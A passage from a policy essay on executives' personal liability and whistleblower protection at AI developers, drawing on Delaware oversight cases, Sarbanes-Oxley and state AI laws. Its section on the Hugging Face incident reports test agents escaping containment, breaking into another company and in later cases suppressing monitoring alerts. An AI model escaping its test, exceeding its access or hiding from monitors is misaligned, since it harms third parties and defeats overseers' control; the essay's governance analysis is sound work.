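In this example, a company would buy the precaution only if the company were worth more than $50 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI are worth far more than that, so the risk of a $100 billion disaster would give them reason to buy it, provided they expected to pay the damages. If victims had only a 40% chance of winning in court, the expected bill would fall to $0.4 billion and the precaution would again look too expensive. The damages from a disaster costing many trillions would exceed even these companies' value. Fines under the state AI laws are at most $3 million per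 violation, too small to change this calculation much.

Personal liability can change the decision because executives bear so little of the cost of a precaution. Suppose the executive in charge owns 0.1% of the $20 billion company and has $50 million in other savings. The precaution would reduce the value of her shares by $0.5 million. Skipping it adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out her shares, an expected loss of $0.2 million, so she skips it. If the disaster would also take all her savings, her expected loss rises by 1% of $50 million, to $0.7 million, and she buys the precaution.

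The threat of losing personal savings works only under fairly narrow conditions. With $20 million in savings, her expected loss would be $0.4 million and she would skip the precaution again. A founder who owned 10% of the company would need more than $3 billion in other assets for the threat to make a difference. If the company or an insurer pays on her behalf, her savings are safe and the original gap returns in full. A prison sentence is harder to avoid this way because nobody else can serve it.

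In practice, the company or its insurer usually pays when directors and officers are held liable. Delaware lets companies reimburse directors and officers who acted in good faith, and buy insurance for them even against claims the company may not reimburse. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, reports only 13 cases in 25 years, including Enron, in which outside directors of listed American companies paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets.

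### Certificates, rats and named bankers

Lawmakers have four main models for reaching individuals, and they differ most in what the other side has to prove.

| Model | Who can be liable | What the other side must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed certification of accounts | Chief executive and chief financial officer | They signed knowing that the report was wrong | $5 million and 20 years in prison |
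| Duty of oversight | Directors and officers | They knowingly neglected their duty | No fixed limit, and damages go to the company |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Officers with authority over the problem | A violation occurred and they had the power to prevent it | Usually a year in prison and a fine |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Managers approved by the regulator | The firm broke a rule in their area and they did not take reasonable steps | Unlimited fine and a ban from the industry |

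Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the two top executives of a listed company to sign a certification with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts give a fair picture. They must also have evaluated the company's controls recently and told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Section 906 requires a separate, shorter certification, and the criminal penalties apply to that one. Many executives now ask the managers below them to sign similar statements, which helps with what Bovens called the problem of many hands.

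In the first big prosecution under section 906, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, in 2005. HealthSouth had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and all five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said they had deceived him. Convictions under section 906 have remained rare. Investors also seem to have learned little from the signatures. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), by Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues, found that when regulators first ordered large companies to certify their accounts in 2002, share prices hardly responded to whether executives had met the deadline. Investors may already have known which accounts to distrust, and the study could not measure how many executives became more careful before signing.

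Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer can be convicted without proof that he knew of the violation. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, wrote to Park, and found more a few months later. Park said he had assigned sanitation to subordinates he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer can avoid liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

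Other officers have received heavier penalties under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg producer, each received three months in jail after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although prosecutors did not claim that they knew the eggs were contaminated. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $34.5 million between them. Purdue pleaded guilty again in 2020, to crimes that began in the same month as the executives' pleas, so the threat of personal liability evidently did not reform the company.

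Britain created its Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to show which banker was responsible for what. Since 2016, each senior manager of a bank has needed the regulator's approval and a written statement of responsibilities. Banks may not pay a manager's fine, which closes one of the gaps found in the American system. Large banks must also hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for years, so that some of the money can be taken away even if they have spent the rest.

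One of the few fines under the regime followed an IT failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts for weeks. Five years later, the regulator fined the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for accepting a supplier's assurances that it was ready without properly checking them. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the firms were answering a survey from their own regulator.

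### The duty of oversight

Delaware's duty of oversight is the most important version for AI developers, because it already applies to those incorporated there. Directors must set up a system that brings them information about serious risks, and must not knowingly ignore that information. The duty is also called the Caremark duty, after a health company that paid about $250 million over unlawful payments to doctors. In the 1996 Caremark case, the judge called a claim for breach of this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

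One difficulty is that the claim belongs to the company, so shareholders can pursue it only by asking the board to sue or by showing that most directors could not judge the matter fairly. Another is that the claim requires directors to have known they were failing in their duties. Even gross negligence is not enough, as Zurn (2026) explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

For two decades, shareholders who sued directors for failing to oversee their company almost always lost. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a suit to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to VanHofwegen's summary of the case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and allegedly none reached the board. The company answered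 that it had followed federal food rules. *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Food Safety News, 2019) quotes the court's reply that this showed only what managers were doing. The directors needed their own system for monitoring a risk so central to the business. The case later settled for $60 million.

Boeing's shareholders then used the same argument after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The court let their claim proceed, and the directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also created a board committee for aircraft safety, added directors with relevant expertise and set up regular reporting to the board.

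In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. This time they had three years of detailed safety reports to the board, and they used 95 pages of their complaint to present these as "red flags", or warnings that the directors had ignored. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She found that much of the reporting concerned ordinary manufacturing difficulties, that some warnings had never reached the directors in any specific form, and that others were unrelated to the panel. Managers had told the board that employees kept certifying steps incorrectly and that efforts to stop this had not yet helped meaningfully. Zurn did not count this as a red flag either, because managers were still working on the problem.

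Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) reduces the test to three parts. The warning must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, the directors must consciously ignore it, and the warning must closely relate to the harm that followed. Across the two Boeing cases, the duty made a careless board organise itself and then protected that board when the factory failed again. A cynical board could collect reports mainly as a legal defence, although Boeing's safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years.

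The duty also applies to executives. In January 2023 a Delaware judge allowed a claim that McDonald's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*). Five weeks later the judge dismissed the whole lawsuit (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023). Shareholders had failed to implicate the directors, so the board kept the power to decide whether to sue Fairhurst. In practice, an executive's liability therefore depends on directors who may have approved of the executive's conduct.

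Some claims do survive a motion to dismiss. In September 2025 the same court let oversight claims proceed in a case about the drug maker Teligent, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). Food, aircraft and drugs are all subject to extensive safety law, which AI has mostly lacked.

### Breaking the law versus taking a risk

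In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of the coming mortgage crisis. The losses were enormous, but mortgage lending was legal, and deciding how much to lend was the directors' job. Directors have wide freedom to take business risks, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law. Judge Morgan Zurn relied on this distinction in the Boeing case.

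This protects directors from liability for some of an AI developer's most dangerous decisions. A board might hear that a model is unusually good at hacking, that the team watching it is too small, and that the tests will go ahead anyway. If no law governs such tests, the directors are weighing speed against safety much as Citigroup's directors weighed profit against default. Shareholders would have to show that the directors took such a risk in outright bad faith, which is rare. Judges have said that such a case is possible but have never imposed liability in one.

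The state AI laws affect directors' personal liability more than their small fines suggest. A large frontier developer now breaks California law if it breaks a promise in its safety framework, such as a promise to monitor dangerous tests continuously. Directors who learn of the violation and let it continue are knowingly allowing the company to break the law, not just taking a business risk. In a case about Massey Energy, a coal company where 29 miners had died, a Delaware judge held that directors are disloyal to a company if they knowingly make it profit from breaking the law. This applies even if the fine would be less than the profit.

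But this gives directors a personal reason to prefer a vague framework. Legislators could reduce that incentive by writing a few minimum duties into the law, such as monitoring every test of a model that can hack.

California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk depends less on what the company has promised. It also covers false statements about how developers manage that risk and, for large developers, about whether they comply with their framework. The ban exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a false statement that is honest but careless still breaks the law.

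A press officer might write that all dangerous tests run "under constant supervision" because an engineer told her so last year, while the head of security knows that nobody has supervised them at weekends since March. The press officer believes what she wrote, but the company has probably not acted reasonably, since anyone who asked the head of security would have learned the truth. If the head of security also read the draft and kept quiet, it is hard to say the company made the statement in good faith. Courts have not yet settled whose knowledge counts under this provision.

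Even then, the fine falls on the company. The ban helps hold individuals liable only indirectly, when shareholders can show that directors or officers knew of the false statement and did not correct it. Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, by lawyers at Akerman, found no final Delaware decision that applied the duty of oversight to failures of AI governance. Shareholders make a related claim in a pending suit in a California federal court. They allege, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, that Google's parent trained models unlawfully on creative works, images and voices while its directors ignored the warnings. That case rests on copyright and privacy law, so it fits the established pattern better than a case about dangerous capabilities would.

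Some companies can also avoid Delaware law by reincorporating in another state. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Texas has since allowed listed companies to block shareholders who own less than 3% from suing on the company's behalf.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that agents had escaped from one of its tests and broken into Hugging Face. Personal liability depends most on what people knew beforehand, and on that question the admitted facts are mixed with reports and accusations.

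| Statement | Who makes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff let the test continue | OpenAI, in its technical report | Admitted |
| Two employees warned executives months earlier that monitoring was inadequate | The New York Times, from emails it saw | Reported |
| The company added no safeguards in response | The employees | Reported |
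| OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public | California's attorney general | Alleged, and OpenAI objects to the suit |
| Employees or officers knowingly or blindly caused the intrusion | An advocacy group | Alleged, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before the June alert. OpenAI conceded in its own investigation that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

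*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that executives responded to staff warnings by insisting on the release schedule. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has channels for reporting them, according to a Chinese account of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

Two lawsuits about the incident followed within seven weeks. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a court to bar OpenAI from causing further unauthorised access. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the non-profit's founder wants the law to tie such harm to "a responsible human" or a company. California law already prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. OpenAI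 responded that the suit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents while assuring the public that it kept them under constant oversight. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the risky parts of its business (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent incident*). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem and that the suit singles it out (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI,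 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta names as defendants the company, the foundation that controls it and a hundred unidentified parties, which California allows so that plaintiffs can add people later. He names no director or officer. In November, four non-profits brought a wider suit against five developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also names only companies and the OpenAI Foundation.

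The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI should replace its management and that the directors should be liable if they do nothing. Under the Boeing test, it would be difficult to hold the directors liable for what happened before July.

The shareholders' best point is the connection between warning and harm. The employees complained about poor monitoring of models in testing, and a model in testing then escaped without OpenAI noticing for days. That connection is much closer than any in the second Boeing case. It is less clear whether the emails signalled illegality. A complaint about weak monitoring resembles the general worries that Zurn dismissed, unless OpenAI's published framework promised the missing monitoring, in which case the executives would have been reading about a breach of California law. Bonta alleges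 that OpenAI broke internal policies, but an internal policy may be stricter than the framework and have no legal force.

The directors have a simpler defence, because the reported emails went to executives and the June alert went to staff on duty. Nobody has published evidence that either reached the board. In the Blue Bell case, the absence of reports counted against the directors because they had no system for getting any. OpenAI has a safety committee, so shareholders would have to show that it did little in practice.

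A claim against the executives who answered the emails looks more promising, because they knew of the concern and decided to go ahead. But a judge would presume that they believed, perhaps wrongly, that the tests were safe enough, and shareholders would need evidence of something worse than an honest mistake. The board would probably keep control of the claim, as it did at McDonald's.

Each incident makes the test easier for shareholders to meet. After July, no director of a major AI developer can plausibly claim not to know that agents in testing may attack other companies. OpenAI's directors also know about the later cases in which agents suppressed the alerts meant to catch them. If they did nothing and a similar attack followed, a judge would see a specific warning closely connected to the harm, and probably illegality. They can protect themselves, as Boeing's directors did, by setting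 up proper reporting and making sure managers respond. The duty may therefore do more to improve conduct after the first disaster than to prevent it.

### What AI executives could sign

None of the three state laws requires AI executives to certify safety or fines them personally if a certification is wrong. In Illinois, the outside auditor signs the safety audit. The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would make developers liable, but that liability would not by itself extend to executives' personal assets.

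The section 302 certificate already partly covers listed developers. It applies to everything in a company's quarterly and annual reports, including any statements about safety. The chief executives of Alphabet and Meta therefore certify those statements now, and Anthropic's will do so once its shares trade. But because the law protects investors, it does not cover a false reassurance that would not matter to a shareholder, or one that appears only in a safety document on the company's website.

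New York has a closer model. Its Department of Financial Services, which will enforce the state's AI law, already requires banks and insurers to file a yearly statement about their cybersecurity. The highest-ranking executive and the head of security must sign it. They can certify that the company materially complied with the rules, or admit that it did not and explain how it will fix the problem. The second option makes honesty easier, since an executive whose company did not comply does not have to choose between lying and refusing to sign.

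An AI certificate could follow this pattern, with the company sending it to the state alongside each summary of the risks from internal use. The chief executive and the head of safety would state which dangerous tests the company had run, whether staff had monitored them as promised, who had granted exceptions, and whether the board committee had received all serious warnings. They would certify this to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiries. An officer who knowingly signed a false certificate would face a personal fine that neither the company nor an insurer would be allowed to pay.

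The certificate is limited to facts that someone can check because there is no agreed measure of safety. An executive who certified safety in general would be signing an opinion, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that the executive knew it was false.

If such a rule had applied in the spring of 2026, the executives who received the two employees' emails would have had a deadline by which to report the complaint, fix the monitoring or sign a statement they had reason to doubt. Some might have signed. But none of them could have replied to the employees and then forgotten the matter, and an investigator would now have a signed document to compare with the emails.

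### Over-caution, scapegoats and talent

Executives might become too careful. If the executive who owns 0.1% of the company dreads prison as much as losing $300 million, a 1% chance of prison is as bad for her as losing $3 million. To avoid that risk, she would approve a $2 billion precaution that prevents $1 billion of expected harm, because her shares would lose only $2 million in value. Shareholders would lose money, and patients or programmers who had to wait for a useful model would also be worse off.

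The danger is greatest under a rule like the one in Park, where an executive can go to prison without having known of the violation. Certification creates less of it, because an executive can avoid the penalty by telling the truth, without delaying the release. For most risks, I expect legislators would do better with rules that make liability depend on what the executive knew. Strict liability for individuals makes more sense for a few simple duties, such as keeping a dangerous test disconnected from the internet, where an executive can easily find out what the rule requires and hire people to enforce it.

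A second worry is that companies will arrange for somebody junior to take the blame. At TSB, the regulator fined the chief information officer but not the chief executive. An AI developer could give its head of safety an impressive title and a large salary but no power to delay a release. Punishing that person would leave the people who set the deadlines unpunished.

The British approach handles this better than the American ones because the regulator knows in advance who is responsible for what. OpenAI employees told the New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved (凤凰网, *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 2026). Under a regime like Britain's, a document would establish who was responsible, without relying on anonymous employees. A legislator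 could also require that whoever can order a release be accountable for it, so that responsibility could not shift to someone without authority.

Personal liability may also deter good people from becoming directors or officers. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang found in 2009 that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had raised directors' pay and roughly doubled the cost of insuring them. Companies still filled their boards, often with lawyers, financial experts and retired executives. AI developers have fewer candidates to choose from, and a researcher who feared a lawsuit could move to a rival in another country.

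A liability rule that covered only the few people who approve tests and releases would not apply to most researchers. Those few are among the best paid people in the world, and bankers in London have continued to accept similar terms. The more serious risk is that a cautious executive would resign rather than sign for a company she did not trust, leaving the decision to someone less careful. A regulator could at least learn from her departure by requiring the company to report it and asking her privately why she left.

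## Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

A regulator can notice when an officer resigns rather than sign a certificate. But most people who learn of a danger inside an AI developer are more junior, and nobody outside knows what they know. Whistleblower laws help them pass it on by protecting them from retaliation and sometimes by paying them. These laws support what McCubbins and Schwartz call "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on others to report problems, in a setting where everyone close enough to see the problem works for the company. Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections among the key instruments for making AI developers more transparent.

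### The parts of a whistleblower law

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a typical whistleblower protection. It protects employees of listed companies and of their contractors when they report suspected fraud against shareholders, breaches of the securities regulator's rules, or a few other kinds of fraud. They may report to a federal agency, to Congress, or to a superior or colleague with the authority to investigate. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

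An employee punished for whistleblowing has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can go to federal court if the department doesn't decide within 180 days of the complaint. An employee who wins gets the job back, along with lost pay, interest and legal costs.

The burden of proof often decides these cases, because a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. Suppose an engineer emails her manager that nobody watches dangerous tests at weekends, and loses her job two months later after a poor performance review. Under section 806, she only has to show that the email contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the employee does not have to prove the employer meant to retaliate.

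Protection can at best put employees back where they were. Two other American laws also pay them.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Dodd-Frank programme | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Fraud on shareholders and some related offences | Breaches of securities law | Fraud on the federal government |
| Recipient | Federal agency, Congress or a superior | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A federal court, in secret at first, and the Justice Department |
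| Remedy for retaliation | Reinstatement and back pay | Reinstatement and double back pay | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| Reward | None | 10 to 30% of the money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million | Normally 15 to 30% of the money recovered |

The False Claims Act dates from 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union army. It lets an insider sue a company on the government's behalf, and the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. The company can owe three times what the government lost. Congress created the Dodd-Frank whistleblower programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. By the autumn of 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people through the programme.

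A company can undermine these protections and rewards by having its staff sign away the right to talk. SEC rules therefore forbid obstructing anyone who wants to contact the commission about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss them without its lawyers' permission. The SEC had no evidence that the promise had silenced anyone, but considered the wording itself a violation.

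### What studies of fraud have found

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees made 17% of the detections, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that as a result they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

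The study also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays many health care bills, so insiders can claim rewards under the False Claims Act. But health care differs from other industries in many ways and supplied only a small number of the cases, so the gap cannot all be attributed to the rewards. The study also covers only detected frauds.

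Philip Berger and Heemin Lee came closer to isolating the effect of rewards in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, some states already paid people who exposed frauds on the state, which could include frauds at companies whose shares the state's pension fund owned. Staff at other companies gained a financial reason to report fraud only with the Act. Accounting fraud at these companies fell by 12 to 22% relative to companies where staff could already earn rewards. This result is perhaps the more useful one for AI because it concerns preventing fraud.

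Protection without rewards has a weaker record. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge, partly because officials read the law narrowly and enforced its filing deadline strictly. Some of the losing claims were surely weak, but an employee deciding whether to speak would still have been unwise to rely on the law.

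### OpenAI's exit papers and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company's exit papers asked him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, although he stood to lose shares he had already earned, worth nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The papers also forbade people who signed to reveal that the promise existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

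After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released former staff from the promise. No law had clearly protected Kokotajlo, who kept his equity because the coverage embarrassed the company's executives.

In June, 13 people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reports that eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two had worked at Google DeepMind. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles: not to make or enforce agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks; to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation; to support a culture of open criticism; and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other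 channels have failed. The last principle goes beyond what American whistleblower laws generally allow.

One signer, Jacob Hilton, credited OpenAI with dropping the promise but wrote that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former researcher, had already said that he was fired after sending OpenAI's board a memo about weak security. By his account, quoted in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal and accused him of sharing internal information. Senators who wrote to OpenAI that summer noted that it required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether it followed such policies itself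 (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*).

Such disputes have continued. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. In June a former xAI engineer sued in California, claiming the company had fired him for repeatedly warning about its chatbot Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). Outsiders cannot tell who is right in either case, so the burden of proof matters a great deal.

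### Warnings about things that are legal

The signers of the letter had a legal problem that better contracts would not have solved. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signers feared involved nothing illegal. In 2024, a researcher who thought that a company was training a model it could not control could offer only an argument, whereas a bank clerk who reports a forged signature can cite a statute.

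The state AI laws narrow this gap indirectly. When the law requires a large frontier developer to follow its own safety framework, an employee who reports a breach of it is reporting a violation of the law. But if the framework is vague, employees have very little to report.

The other solution is to protect reports of danger even when no law has been broken. Federal law has done this for government employees since 1978, if the danger to public health or safety is "substantial and specific". In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. Her superiors dismissed her, and she got her job back in 2011. No law set a minimum number of officers, so she would probably have lost if only reports of illegality had been protected.

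Sayidali and colleagues rightly observe that judges have not required a catastrophe before applying this standard. But judges do consider how likely the harm is and how soon it might come, and a speculative danger at some indefinite date does not qualify. An employee's report that a particular model escaped its test environment twice last week should qualify. A general fear of superintelligence, even a well-founded one, probably would not, because the employee could not show when or how the harm would happen.

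### Three states, the European Union and a federal bill

| | Whom it protects | Protected reports of danger | Outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI act | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | "Specific and substantial" danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities |
| New York's general labour law | Employees and individual contractors, current and former | "Substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, normally after an attempt to tell the employer |
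| Illinois's AI act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | Attorney general's hotline |
| EU directive | Nearly anyone with a work connection to the company | None as such, only breaches of EU law | National authorities, the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Employees and contractors, current and former | Failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger | Federal agencies, Congress |

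None of the five offers a reward. All of them also protect reports of at least some kinds of illegality.

California's and Illinois's AI acts protect only a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who happens to see test agents connecting to the internet does not clearly qualify, and neither does a contractor who tests models for dangerous answers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The definition may also encourage companies to give few people official responsibility for safety.

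The gap the critics identify is real but smaller than it looks. California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to the government or to a superior. The network engineer is therefore protected if the open connection breaks the company's published framework, but not if it is merely dangerous. Even an employee covered by the act must believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk as the act defines it, which excludes an agent that might shut down a single small hospital.

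Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois act expressly gives private individuals no right to sue under it, and does not list retaliation among the failures that carry fines of up to $3 million. A dismissed researcher would do better under the state's general whistleblower law, which since 2025 has covered any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger. Illinois now belongs beside New York, which Sayidali and colleagues treat as the only exception among the states on this point. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to submit reports through her office's secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

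California and Illinois also require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), studied nearly two million reports made through such channels at over a thousand companies. Companies that received more reports later had about 7% fewer lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements. More reports seem to be a sign that staff trust the channel, at least in ordinary companies. Anonymity may be harder to preserve in a small team of AI researchers, where perhaps four people know about any given test.

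The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. If a worker shows that she made a report and was then treated badly, her employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. She may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if she has good reason to believe that the danger is imminent, which is the most generous rule on public disclosure in the table. A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel too, but if she were fired for it, a European court could do little to get her job back.

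### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill protects reports of violations of federal law, dangers the developer has failed to address, and security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. Aschenbrenner's memo, as he describes it, would fit the security clause. The bill uses the same burden of proof as section 806. An employee who wins would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

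Employees would have up to six years to sue in federal court, but they could lose that right by missing a much earlier deadline. They would first have to complain to the Department of Labor under the rules of an aviation safety law, which allows only 90 days. Congress extended the same deadline in section 806 to 180 days in 2010, and the drafters could easily do so here.

The bill would also have given Kokotajlo only limited protection. It would have barred OpenAI from punishing him for speaking to a senator or a regulator. But under his exit papers, he risked losing his shares unless he promised not to criticise the company at all, and the bill does not protect statements to the public.

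In early December 2026, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act remains a proposal. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* recorded no action on the bill in the year after the Senate referred it to the committee on health, education and labour. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman to support the bill. MeriTalk named Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, as leaders of a matching House bill. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, but the final votes had not yet taken place.

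### Resigning in public

The best-known AI insiders of 2026 did not use any of these laws. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). The post received 104 million views within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken", according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI said that it was strengthening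 its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Public resignations and protected disclosures have different uses. Coxon told millions of people what he thought, and Hubinger's answer made it hard to dismiss him as a crank. But a judgement about a company's attitude gives an investigator little to pursue, and someone who has resigned can no longer see what the company does next. An employee who sends the attorney general the log of a failed test may attract no public attention, but the attorney general can use the log to demand the rest of the records. The employee can also stay in her job and continue to send evidence.

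Boeing fired two auditors who tested its financial controls after they spoke to a Seattle newspaper. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that section 806 did not protect them, because it covers only reports to listed recipients, and newspapers are not among them. Neither that section nor the federal bill would have protected Coxon's post. Even if he had written to the attorney general instead, he might not have been a covered employee in California, because he trained models and did not manage their risks.

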